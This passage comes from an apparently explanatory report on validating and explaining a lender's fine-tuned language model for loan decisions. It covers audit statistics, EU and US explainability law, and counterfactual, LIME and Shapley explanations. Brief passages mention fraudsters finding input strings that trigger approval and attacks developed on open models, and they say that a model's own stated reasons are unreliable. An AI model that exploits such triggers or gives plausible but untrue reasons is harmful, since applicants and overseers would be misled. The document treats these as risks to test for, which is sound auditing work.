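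Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give more weight to testing outputs. They argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it provides the most conclusive evidence. An observed output definitely came from the system, whereas a suspicious document in the training data may have had no effect on it. A thousand web pages disparaging people from one region would give an auditor reason to test how the lender treats applicants from there, but would not prove that it treats them badly. Output tests also work on any type of model, so a regulator could apply the same test to a language model and a scorecard.

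The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits leave some things unchecked, such as whether the developer followed good practice, and that auditors often need additional access. Casper and colleagues don't propose abandoning test sets. The papers disagree mainly over how much access auditors should get when a developer wants to protect its secrets. With an open-weight model, that question is largely settled for the weights.

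The lender should rely mostly on output tests to judge whether the model ranks borrowers well and how often it makes ordinary mistakes, because those are facts about outputs. No available method could establish a default rate by inspecting the model's 32 billion weights. White-box methods are more valuable against people who set out to trick the system. Casper and colleagues note that attackers used an open model to develop some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4, then transferred them. Anyone can download the lender's base model as easily as the lender did, so the lender should search for such attacks before a fraudster does.

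### The lender's tests in numbers

Suppose the lender wants to know how often its system makes a serious factual error, such as treating a monthly income as an annual one. Reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen recommendations against the applications and find no such error. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

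$$(1-p)^{n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n} = \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

If the lender makes 200,000 decisions, a failure rate of 0.1% means 200 failures. To lower the bound to 10 failures in 200,000, reviewers would have to check about 60,000 cases without finding a failure, which is more than the 40,000 applications in the fine-tuning set. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or about 316 failures.

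The calculation assumes that future applications resemble the sample. It needs some assumption like this because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a finite number of queries can't by itself guarantee anything about a black-box system. The assumption is reasonable for honest applicants in a stable economy, but it fails for a fraudster who has found a string that triggers approval, because a random sample of past applications would contain no such string. It may also fail for small groups. If only 30 of the 3,000 cases came from self-employed applicants, the same formula gives an upper bound of about 10% for them, so the lender should sample more cases from any group it worries about.

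The lender also needs to compare results across groups. Suppose the system recommends approval for 45% of applicants in one group and 60% in another. The ratio is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under a US rule of thumb from federal hiring guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a warning sign. Four-fifths isn't a legal threshold for lending, and a ratio above it doesn't prove that a lender is treating people fairly.

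Sample size matters as much as the ratio. If the figures come from 400 applicants in the first group and 1,600 in the second, a standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.84. The lender can be fairly sure that the two approval rates differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. With ten times as many applicants in each group, the interval narrows to about 0.72 to 0.78, which is entirely below 0.8.

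Cen and Alur's main proposal is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption and whoever wants to overturn it has to supply the evidence. The lender passes if the regulator presumes that the ratio is at least 0.8 and fails if the regulator presumes that it is below 0.8, because the smaller sample isn't enough to overturn either presumption. Statistics can't determine which presumption is right, so the regulator has to choose one, preferably before seeing the results.

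A low ratio also doesn't show its cause. The first group might have lower incomes or higher debts on average, so the lender should compare applicants with similar finances. It can also change only the name or birthplace in 1,000 applications and count how many recommendations change. Comparing applicants with similar finances can hide past discrimination in pay, and changing names or birthplaces can miss a model that infers group membership from an address or writing style. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for ordinary consumer loans about their race, so analysts often estimate it from surnames and addresses, which introduces errors into the comparison.

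### What to repeat after each fine-tune

Every result above applies only to the weights that were tested, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour more widely than intended. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even benign fine-tuning can cause harmful behaviour in a model that was relatively safe when released. The lender therefore can't rely on the developer's safety tests to validate the fine-tuned model, or on its own tests of last year's version to validate this year's.

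After each fine-tune, the lender should repeat all the behavioural tests: the back-test, the search for factual errors, the group comparisons, the rewording test and the search for attacks. It can keep its records of the architecture and pretraining data as long as the base model is the same. It should also test again after changing the standing instructions or compressing the weights more heavily, even though the model has not been retrained.

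The 2011 guidance recommends running the old and new versions side by side on cases with known outcomes. Suppose they disagree on 240 of 3,000 past loans, and repayment shows the new version was right on 130 and the old one on 110. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The lender would have little evidence of an improvement, yet 8% of the borrowers would have received a different recommendation. Under the guidance, a new version that doesn't outperform the old one probably needs further work before replacing it.

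Repeating the full validation costs much more than retraining the model. By the earlier estimate, one fine-tuning run costs the lender about $32 in computing, while checking 3,000 recommendations by hand, at ten minutes each, takes 500 hours. A lender that fine-tuned on fresh applications twice a year would need 1,000 hours a year for these checks. It might reasonably skip some updates, as long as it records why.

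The imbalance in cost also makes it tempting to train many versions and keep the best one. Suppose 20 versions each have a true failure rate of 0.1%. Each has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 64%, if their failures are unrelated. The chosen version's clean record would then be mostly luck. To avoid this, the lender can choose a version using one set of applications and validate it on another set that the developers have never seen. Once the developers have spent several rounds fixing problems found with the second set, it has become part of development too, and the validators need new cases.

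## What do explainability rules demand, and for whom?

The lender can learn how often its system makes a serious mistake by checking 3,000 recommendations, but that doesn't explain to a refused applicant why she can't have the loan. Explainability rules address questions like hers, and they differ widely because lawmakers and supervisors wrote them for different readers. An applicant needs to know what counted against her, while a supervisor wants to know whether the lender has the model under control.

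| Reader | Rule | What the reader should get | Does it apply in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant, EU | GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | the procedure and principles applied to her data | yes |
| Applicant, EU | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | a clear explanation of the credit assessment | yes, through national law |
| Applicant, EU | AI Act, Article 86 | the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | probably not |
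| Applicant, US | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B | the specific principal reasons | yes |
| Applicant, Colorado | SB 26-189 | a plain-language description of the system's role | from 1 January 2027 |
| Loan officer, EU | AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | the means to interpret the output and overrule it | from 2 December 2027 |
| Bank supervisor | model risk guidance | evidence that the bank controls the risk | depends on the country |

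### The refused applicant in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, generally protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The preamble gives the example of an online credit application being refused automatically. A company may still decide this way if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

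Article 22(4) largely forbids automated decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. A lender can leave such data out of a scorecard, but it is harder to keep out of a language model that processes applicants' written explanations along with their figures. An applicant explaining a gap in her income, for example, may well mention an illness. Unless a narrow public-interest ground applies, the lender would need her explicit consent to use that information, or a way to remove it before the model processes her explanation.

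Article 22 may apply to the lender even though a loan officer makes the final decision. The relevant judgment is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that any harm came from the independent decisions of the companies using them. The Court disagreed, the National Law Review reports, and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

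In SCHUFA, one company produced the score and another used it, so the judgment doesn't directly cover a lender that does both, but its reasoning fits that case well. If the lender's officers accept 99 of every 100 recommended refusals, they are drawing strongly on the model. The override records the lender keeps for validation would then also be evidence on whether Article 22 applies.

### What the Court required in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

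*SCHUFA* left open how much a company must explain. The CJEU addressed this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator refused a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more, and lost in 2019.

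CK still got no proper explanation. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, it refused because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had supplied nothing new since then. The agency's earlier information also appeared to be wrong, because it showed CK as having very good credit, while the assessment used to turn her down treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

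A Vienna court then appointed an expert to say what the agency should disclose. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as date of birth and address
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so she could check the explanation. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

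The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism behind an automated decision worked and of its result. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court added that complex operations don't relieve a company of this duty, which is important for anyone using a language model.

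The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the requirement on its own, because an ordinary person can't make sense of either. It suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than the judgment's wording, since it states that the person must be able to understand both which of her data the company used and how it used them. It isn't binding, but it is a sensible reading of a duty to explain "principles".

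### How different data would have changed the result

Researchers call a statement of this kind a counterfactual explanation. One common way to find it is to look for the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \ge \tau$$

Here x is the real application, x′ is a changed version, d measures the size of the change, f is the model's score, and τ is the cutoff for approval.

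Suppose an applicant pays €900 a month on existing debts, and her application scores 0.41, below the approval cutoff of 0.5. The lender runs the application again, changing only the debt payments. The score is 0.47 at €750 and 0.52 at €650. The lender can then tell her that the system would have recommended approval if her debt payments had been about €650 a month. This method requires only the ability to run the model, so even a company that uses a closed model over the internet could use it.

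There will usually be several such statements, and the judgment contains no rule for choosing among them. The same applicant might also have passed with €500 more income, and whether that is a larger change than €250 less in debt payments depends on how the lender defines d. If the lender used a language model, rewording her employment history might have been enough, with no change to her finances. She would surely want to know that, but the lender would be tempted to tell her about the debts instead.

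### Trade secrets and published weights

A company can't refuse an explanation just by calling its method a trade secret. The CJEU held that the company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data. The Court also ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

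*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on a consumer-law blog, calls this a first step because consumers still have no direct right to see how an agency weights their data. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) recommends that companies prepare a simple explanation of the process and the data so that they don't have to disclose any technical details.

An open-weight model weakens the trade-secret argument. Under the EU's definition, a trade secret must be secret, and weights that anyone can download are not. The lender could still claim secrecy for its fine-tuned weights, standing instructions and cutoff.

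However, publishing the weights doesn't fulfil the duty to explain. If a lender sent a refused applicant a link to its base model, she would get 32 billion unlabelled numbers, a clear case of merely communicating a formula. The training recipe wouldn't help her either, because it describes how a developer produced the base model, whereas she is entitled to know how the lender's system used her data. Even Apertus's excellent documentation contains nothing about her application. A lender using a fully open model therefore owes her the same explanation as one using a closed model.

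The Vienna court had also asked whether an explanation must contain enough information for the person to check its accuracy. The CJEU didn't require this. It said that people can check their own personal data through the general right of access, and that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain why its actual assessment differed from what it had told CK. An applicant who doubts an explanation will therefore often need an authority or court to investigate. CK had reason to be suspicious because a good score didn't fit with a refusal. If the agency had sent her a false but plausible explanation, she might never have noticed.

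### The scholarly dispute over a right to explanation

The phrase "genuine right to an explanation" came after eight years of argument over whether the GDPR contained such a right. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued that the GDPR guarantees only an explanation of how a system works in general, not an explanation of a particular decision after it has been made.

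Wachter and colleagues based much of their case on the GDPR's text. The right "to obtain an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71 of the preamble, which isn't binding. Lawmakers had considered putting such a right into the binding articles but left it out. The GDPR also uses the words "meaningful information about the logic involved" in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what companies must tell people when they collect data. No decision has been made at that point, so Wachter and colleagues concluded that the same words in Article 15 couldn't mean an explanation of a decision. They called what remained a limited "right to be informed".

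Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that information is meaningful if it lets a person exercise her rights, and that she can hardly contest a decision without knowing what it was based on. They also rejected the sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining its decisions, because someone who knows how a system works and what data went in can work out why it gave a particular result. That argument is convincing for a scorecard, where a person can add up the points. But someone with a language model's weights and the application can reproduce a refusal exactly and still have no idea why it happened.

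The 2025 judgment is much closer to Selbst and Powles. The Court derived the right from Article 15(1)(h), used recital 71 to support that reading, and reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision unless they understand the reasons for it. It accepted that Articles 13, 14 and 15 belong together but didn't infer that all three cover only general information.

The sceptics were right about some limits, since the judgment concerns decisions covered by Article 22 and doesn't require companies to disclose the whole algorithm. The Court's suggestion about different data also resembles a proposal that Wachter and Mittelstadt made with Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, first circulated in 2017. They intended it as something companies could do whether or not the law required explanations. The judgment doesn't settle how much human involvement takes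 a decision outside Article 22, or what "principles" means for a model that has no list of factors.

### Two newer rights in the EU

For consumer loans, the first of these uncertainties matters less than it did a few weeks ago. Under the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, member states had to apply national rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). Article 18(8) (as reproduced by Lawplayer) gives consumers a right to human intervention whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". That right includes "a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment", covering the logic and risks of the automated processing. Consumers can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision.

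The word "involves" makes this right much broader than the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only "solely" automated decisions. The Directive applies to the lender's system even if loan officers consider every case carefully, so the lender should plan to explain any assessment to any EU applicant who asks. The Directive doesn't define a clear explanation, but national courts will presumably look to Dun & Bradstreet Austria, since the two rules are similar in wording and purpose.

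Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right against deployers of high-risk systems. A person affected by a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the decision-making procedure, and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Like the Consumer Credit Directive, Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes based on the system's output.

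Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The Directive, and often the GDPR, now covers loan applicants, so Article 86 will probably add little for them. It should matter more to someone like a job applicant whom a recruiter rejected after looking at an AI system's ranking. The GDPR may not cover her, because a human made the decision, and hiring has no equivalent of the credit rules.

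It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, but Article 86 is in the chapter on monitoring and enforcement and appears to have kept its original date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on the use of a high-risk system, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. The more natural reading is that nobody can rely on Article 86 until 2 December 2027, though a lawyer could argue that it refers directly to the list in Annex III and so doesn't need the classification rule. Even after that date, Article 86 probably won't cover a system that the lender launched earlier and left unchanged.

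### The refused applicant in the United States

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) creates this duty, and Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) maintains, sets out the details. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give the applicant the specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them.

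The notice must give the lender's principal reasons. Under the regulation's text, quoted in a post on BankersOnline, a lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't omit a principal reason, even if the applicant won't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. For example, if the age of her car was a principal reason, the notice must include "age of automobile".

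In another respect, the US rule demands less than the European one, because the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can cite "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. However, US applicants receive the reasons, or notice of their right to them, whether a person or a model made the decision, and they do not need to know that a machine was involved.

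The commentary describes two acceptable ways for a lender that uses a scoring system to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The following figures are invented.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Average for all applicants |
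|---|---|---|---|
| Existing debts | 10 | 30 | 31 |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 43 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 14 |

The applicant falls 20 points short on debts and 15 on income when compared with applicants who barely passed. When compared with all applicants, the shortfall is 23 points on income and 21 on debts. So even for a simple scorecard, the "main" reason depends partly on the comparison the lender chooses, though a lender that lists both factors would send much the same letter either way.

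The lender's language model doesn't assign points to factors, so neither of the two methods the commentary describes works without changes. The lender could instead replace each item in the application with a typical value and see how much the score changes. The commentary allows other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. But the lender can't run those two methods without points, so it has no results to compare its own with.

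Human review changes which reasons a lender must give for refusing an applicant. If the lender refuses because of the model's score alone, the reasons must come from the model. If the score falls in a middle band and a loan officer then refuses after reviewing the file, the reasons must come from both the model and the officer's review. An officer can't write a plausible reason for a refusal that the model determined.

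### The withdrawn CFPB circulars

The CFPB once directly addressed credit decisions based on complex algorithms, in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to DS News, the circular confirmed that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even if they use black-box models that make those reasons hard to identify. Circular 2023-03 added that the CFPB's sample checklist of reasons is not exhaustive, and that checking a box on it isn't enough if it doesn't accurately tell the applicant why the lender refused her.

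Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The Bureau called the withdrawals "not necessarily final", according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but its page still lists the circulars as withdrawn.

The withdrawn circulars interpreted duties that still exist. Under the notes to Regulation B's sample forms, in a version that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, a lender still can't simply tick the closest reason on the list. If it considers only references from banks, for example, it must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, said in a statement from the group, "The law is still the law." The withdrawal did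 remove the explicit federal statement that a model's complexity is no excuse. But the commentary contains no exception for complex models, so a lender would be unwise to act as if one existed.

A larger change to Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains that the regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, meaning liability for a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others. The National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging the new rule in court. Lenders must still give reasons for a refusal, so a refused applicant can find out that "length of residence" counted against her. But under the current regulation she can't object merely because that factor excludes more people from her ethnic group. Some state laws still allow such claims, so lenders have good reason to keep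 comparing their results across groups.

### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*), and on 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November and noted that California's rules on automated decisions start the same day.

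According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary of the state's new law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe in plain language the role an automated tool played. The person affected can ask for the personal data the tool used, correct factual errors, and request meaningful human review. The 2024 law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, whereas the new law mostly requires notices and gives people rights to respond to them.

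The lender has to disclose less to describe the tool's role than to comply with Regulation B. "An AI system assessed your application and recommended refusal, and a loan officer reviewed its recommendation" would cover much of the description, and it doesn't mention debts or income. The attorney general's rules, due by 1 January, will determine how much more the lender must write. The state published a draft in October. According to Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general has promised to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wants a binding delay of at least a year instead. The bill as introduced exempted certain organisations to the extent that they comply with other laws, so the lender should check whether its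 ECOA notices qualify for an exemption under the final text.

### The loan officer

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are meant for the people who work with a high-risk system. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't clearly require every system to have such features. In the lender's case, its developers would write these instructions for its own loan officers.

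"Interpret" has its everyday meaning here. Suppose an officer sees a recommendation to approve with a score of 0.58. To interpret it, she needs to know how reliable such scores have been and what happened to past borrowers who received them, for example that 9% defaulted, or that the score is unreliable for people with seasonal work. The lender can get this information from validation, without knowing how the model works internally.

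Article 14 requires effective human oversight. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow it, and stop the system. They must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A language model may make this bias worse because it can attach a fluent justification to any recommendation. An officer who reads three persuasive sentences for refusal might check the file less carefully than one who sees only a number. The lender could test this by putting deliberate errors in some applications, giving officers the same applications with and without the generated justification, and comparing how many errors they catch.

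### The bank supervisor

Supervisors are usually interested in how a model works overall rather than why it refused one applicant. *Managing Explanations*, a 2025 paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, looks at what supervisors should do about models that nobody can fully explain. It was published by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. They observe that most guidance on model risk rarely mentions explainability but assumes that models can be explained. A bank can hardly justify a model's design, or have someone challenge it independently, if no one can say how the model reaches its results. The usual explanation techniques don't fully solve the problem because they can be inaccurate or unstable.

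They propose that supervisors allow a bank to use a model that is hard to explain if it performs better than the alternatives and the bank can show that it manages the risks, with safeguards such as careful data governance, close monitoring and human oversight. They also want supervisors to train their staff to assess such models.

For models that help to set a bank's regulatory capital, the cushion it must hold against losses, they suggest tighter limits. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or apply an output floor. The floor limits how far a model can reduce the required capital, which limits the damage from a bad model even if nobody understands how it works. The current international standard for banks' own models sets the floor at 72.5%. In simplified terms, if the standard formula requires €100 million and a bank's model calculates €60 million,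 the bank must hold €72.5 million.

The lender's system recommends loans and doesn't set capital, but the lender could apply the same idea by using the system only for loans below €5,000. This precaution would be sensible and might well satisfy a supervisor, but the trade-off doesn't help the refused applicant. Under Regulation B or the Consumer Credit Directive, the lender can't answer that applicant only by saying that its model is unusually accurate. A model can therefore be acceptable to a banking supervisor and still be unlawful to use for refusing loans if the lender can't give proper reasons.

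### Does any rule require knowledge of the model's internal computation?

None of these rules explicitly requires a lender to describe what happens inside its model, and the CJEU rejected the full algorithm as an explanation. But the GDPR and Regulation B both require the explanation to be true. The lender must state the principles "actually applied" under the GDPR, or the factors "actually considered or scored" under Regulation B. A lender using a scorecard can get these directly from the points, because the points are the whole computation, but a lender using a language model has to investigate to find them.

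The lender can't just list what the applicant submitted, since everything in the application went into the model. It can change the input and see whether the output changes, which is good evidence but can mislead. For example, an applicant's bankruptcy might appear both in a form field and in her written explanation. If the lender removes either mention, the other may be enough to keep the score low, so a test that changes one item at a time would wrongly suggest that the bankruptcy didn't matter. Removing both would show that it did, without opening the model, but the lender would have to think of trying that. The rules leave open the technical question of whether such tests, or the model's own explanation, can reliably give the true reasons.

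The EU rule seems to require less knowledge of a model's internal computation than the US rule, even though it entitles the applicant to a fuller explanation. The CJEU has indicated that it can be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is a fact about the model's outputs. Regulation B's two approved methods both start from the points a system gave each factor, so they depend on the lender being able to see inside its model. A US regulator could accept tests of the outputs instead, but the CFPB hasn't issued guidance accepting them for language models.

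The lender could avoid much of the difficulty by using the language model only to extract income, debts and other facts from the documents, and a conventional scorecard to make the recommendation. The reasons would come from the scorecard's points, and a loan officer could check the extracted facts against the application. The lender would lose whatever accuracy it gains from having the model weigh the applicant's written explanation, so it should measure that gain in its back-tests before deciding that it needs a language model to make the recommendation.

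## Can explanation methods give the true reasons for a language model's decision?

If a language model recommended refusing a loan, the lender has to find out why before it can tell the applicant. The lender can change the application and rerun the model, use a formula to divide the score among the items in the application, or ask the model for its reasons. Asking the model is the easiest of the three, but its answer is the least trustworthy. Rerunning the model can show what would have changed the result, but many different changes could have done so, and nothing in the model identifies one of them as the reason.

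| Method | What the lender does | Does it work through an API? | What the weights add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | looks for a small change that leads to approval | yes | a fixed version, so others can repeat the test |
| LIME | fits a simple formula to the results of many altered applications | yes, if the API returns a score | an exact score and cheap reruns |
| Shapley values | divides the difference from a reference applicant among the items | yes, if the API returns a score | an exact score and cheap reruns |
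| Stated reasons | asks the model, or reads what it wrote before answering | yes, though the API may hide the reasoning | all the text the model wrote |

A lender therefore doesn't need an open-weight model for any of these methods. Only methods that read the model's internal activations require the weights.

### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactuals, such as the earlier statement about debt payments of €650 a month, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different result next time.

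The search for the smallest change needs a formula for comparing changes, such as one that treats €100 less debt as equal to €200 more income. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, describes limiting the search to things the applicant can more easily change. She may be able to pay off a credit card, but she can't quickly lengthen her credit history.

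Anyone who can run the system can check the statement by entering the changed application and seeing whether the system recommends approval. The statement may stop being true after the next fine-tune.

A true counterfactual can leave out the most important reason. Suppose cutting the applicant's debt payments would raise her score to 0.52, just above the cutoff, while removing an old bankruptcy would raise it to 0.80. The search would return the cut in debt payments, because she can't undo a bankruptcy. That advice is useful and might satisfy the EU court, but a US notice would also have to name the bankruptcy, because it was a principal reason.

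### LIME

Feature attribution methods give each item in the application a number for how much it contributed to the result. One of the best known is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works in four steps:

1. It makes many altered copies of the application, for example with some figures changed or some sentences removed.
2. It runs the model on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
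4. It fits a simple linear formula to the results and reads the importance of each item from the formula.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, write this as

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where f is the model, g the simple formula, z an altered copy, and π_x(z) the weight for its closeness to the original application x. The last term, Ω, penalises long formulas.

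The copies are random, so a second run can produce different reasons. LIME also describes the model's behaviour only near the refused application. Suppose the model treats all debt payments above €800 alike. For an applicant who pays €900, small changes in that amount would make little difference, so LIME would rate her debts as unimportant, even if payments of €400 would have got her the loan. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for refusal notices because the nearest approved applicant may be too far from the refused one for a local formula to fit.

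### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. To explain a refused loan, the lender picks a reference applicant it would approve and divides the difference in predicted risk between the two applicants among the items on which they differ.

Suppose the refused applicant earns €1,800 a month and pays €900 on debts, and the model estimates her risk of default at 0.65. Reference applicant A earns €3,000, pays €600 and has a risk of 0.30. The lender runs the model on all four combinations of their incomes and debt payments. The table also includes a second reference applicant, B, who earns €2,200 and pays €200.

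| Income | Debts | Risk with reference A | Risk with reference B |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference's | reference's | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| applicant's | reference's | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| reference's | applicant's | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| applicant's | applicant's | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With reference A, switching to the applicant's income adds 0.15 if the debts are still the reference's, and 0.25 if they are already the applicant's. The Shapley value is the average of the two. The same calculation gives the value for debts:

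$$\text{income} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.45-0.30)+(0.65-0.40)\bigr] = 0.20$$

$$\text{debts} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.40-0.30)+(0.65-0.45)\bigr] = 0.15$$

The two values add up to 0.35, the difference between the two applicants' risks. Her income by itself adds 0.15 and her debts by themselves add 0.10. The other 0.10 appears only when low income and high debts occur together. The method assigns half of it to each, which is a reasonable convention but not a fact about the model.

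With more items, the formula averages over every order in which the lender could switch them:

$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \subseteq K \setminus \{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|K|-|S|-1)!}{|K|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{k\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here K is the set of all items, φ_k is the value for item k, and v(S) is the predicted risk when the items in S come from the applicant and the rest from the reference. Two items take four runs of the model, but 20 items would take about a million, so software usually samples a few orders of the items at random. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) needed about 440 runs per applicant for 21 items. At the chip price used earlier, 440 runs of the lender's model would cost about four cents, so computing costs don't justify skipping the analysis.

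Averaging over orders partly solves the earlier problem of a bankruptcy that appears twice in an application. The Shapley method gives each mention half the effect, because each comes first in half of the orders. Half the effect might still rank below a less important reason, so the lender should treat all mentions of the bankruptcy as one item. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) similarly groups a card's balance, limit and share of the limit in use, because any two of these determine the third.

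### How the reference applicant changes the reasons

Now suppose the lender uses reference B instead:

$$\text{income} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.25-0.20)+(0.65-0.45)\bigr] = 0.125$$

$$\text{debts} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.45-0.20)+(0.65-0.25)\bigr] = 0.325$$

Debts are now by far the main reason, though the applicant, the model and her predicted risk have not changed. Both calculations are correct. They give different reasons because the first compares her with someone who earns much more and the second with someone who owes much less.

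Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often this happens, using simulated credit records and a model made of many small decision trees. They compared each refused applicant first with a random sample of people who had only just passed, then with the people in that group most like the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32% of the refused applicants. When they replaced the model with the true formula behind the simulated defaults, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. The choice of comparison therefore affected the reasons much more than the model's errors did.

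In one case, chosen because the change was large, an applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of her credit limit. The random sample also used 53% on average, so her late payments explained the whole gap. The similar applicants all had late payments too but used only 27% of their limits, so her credit use became the main reason.

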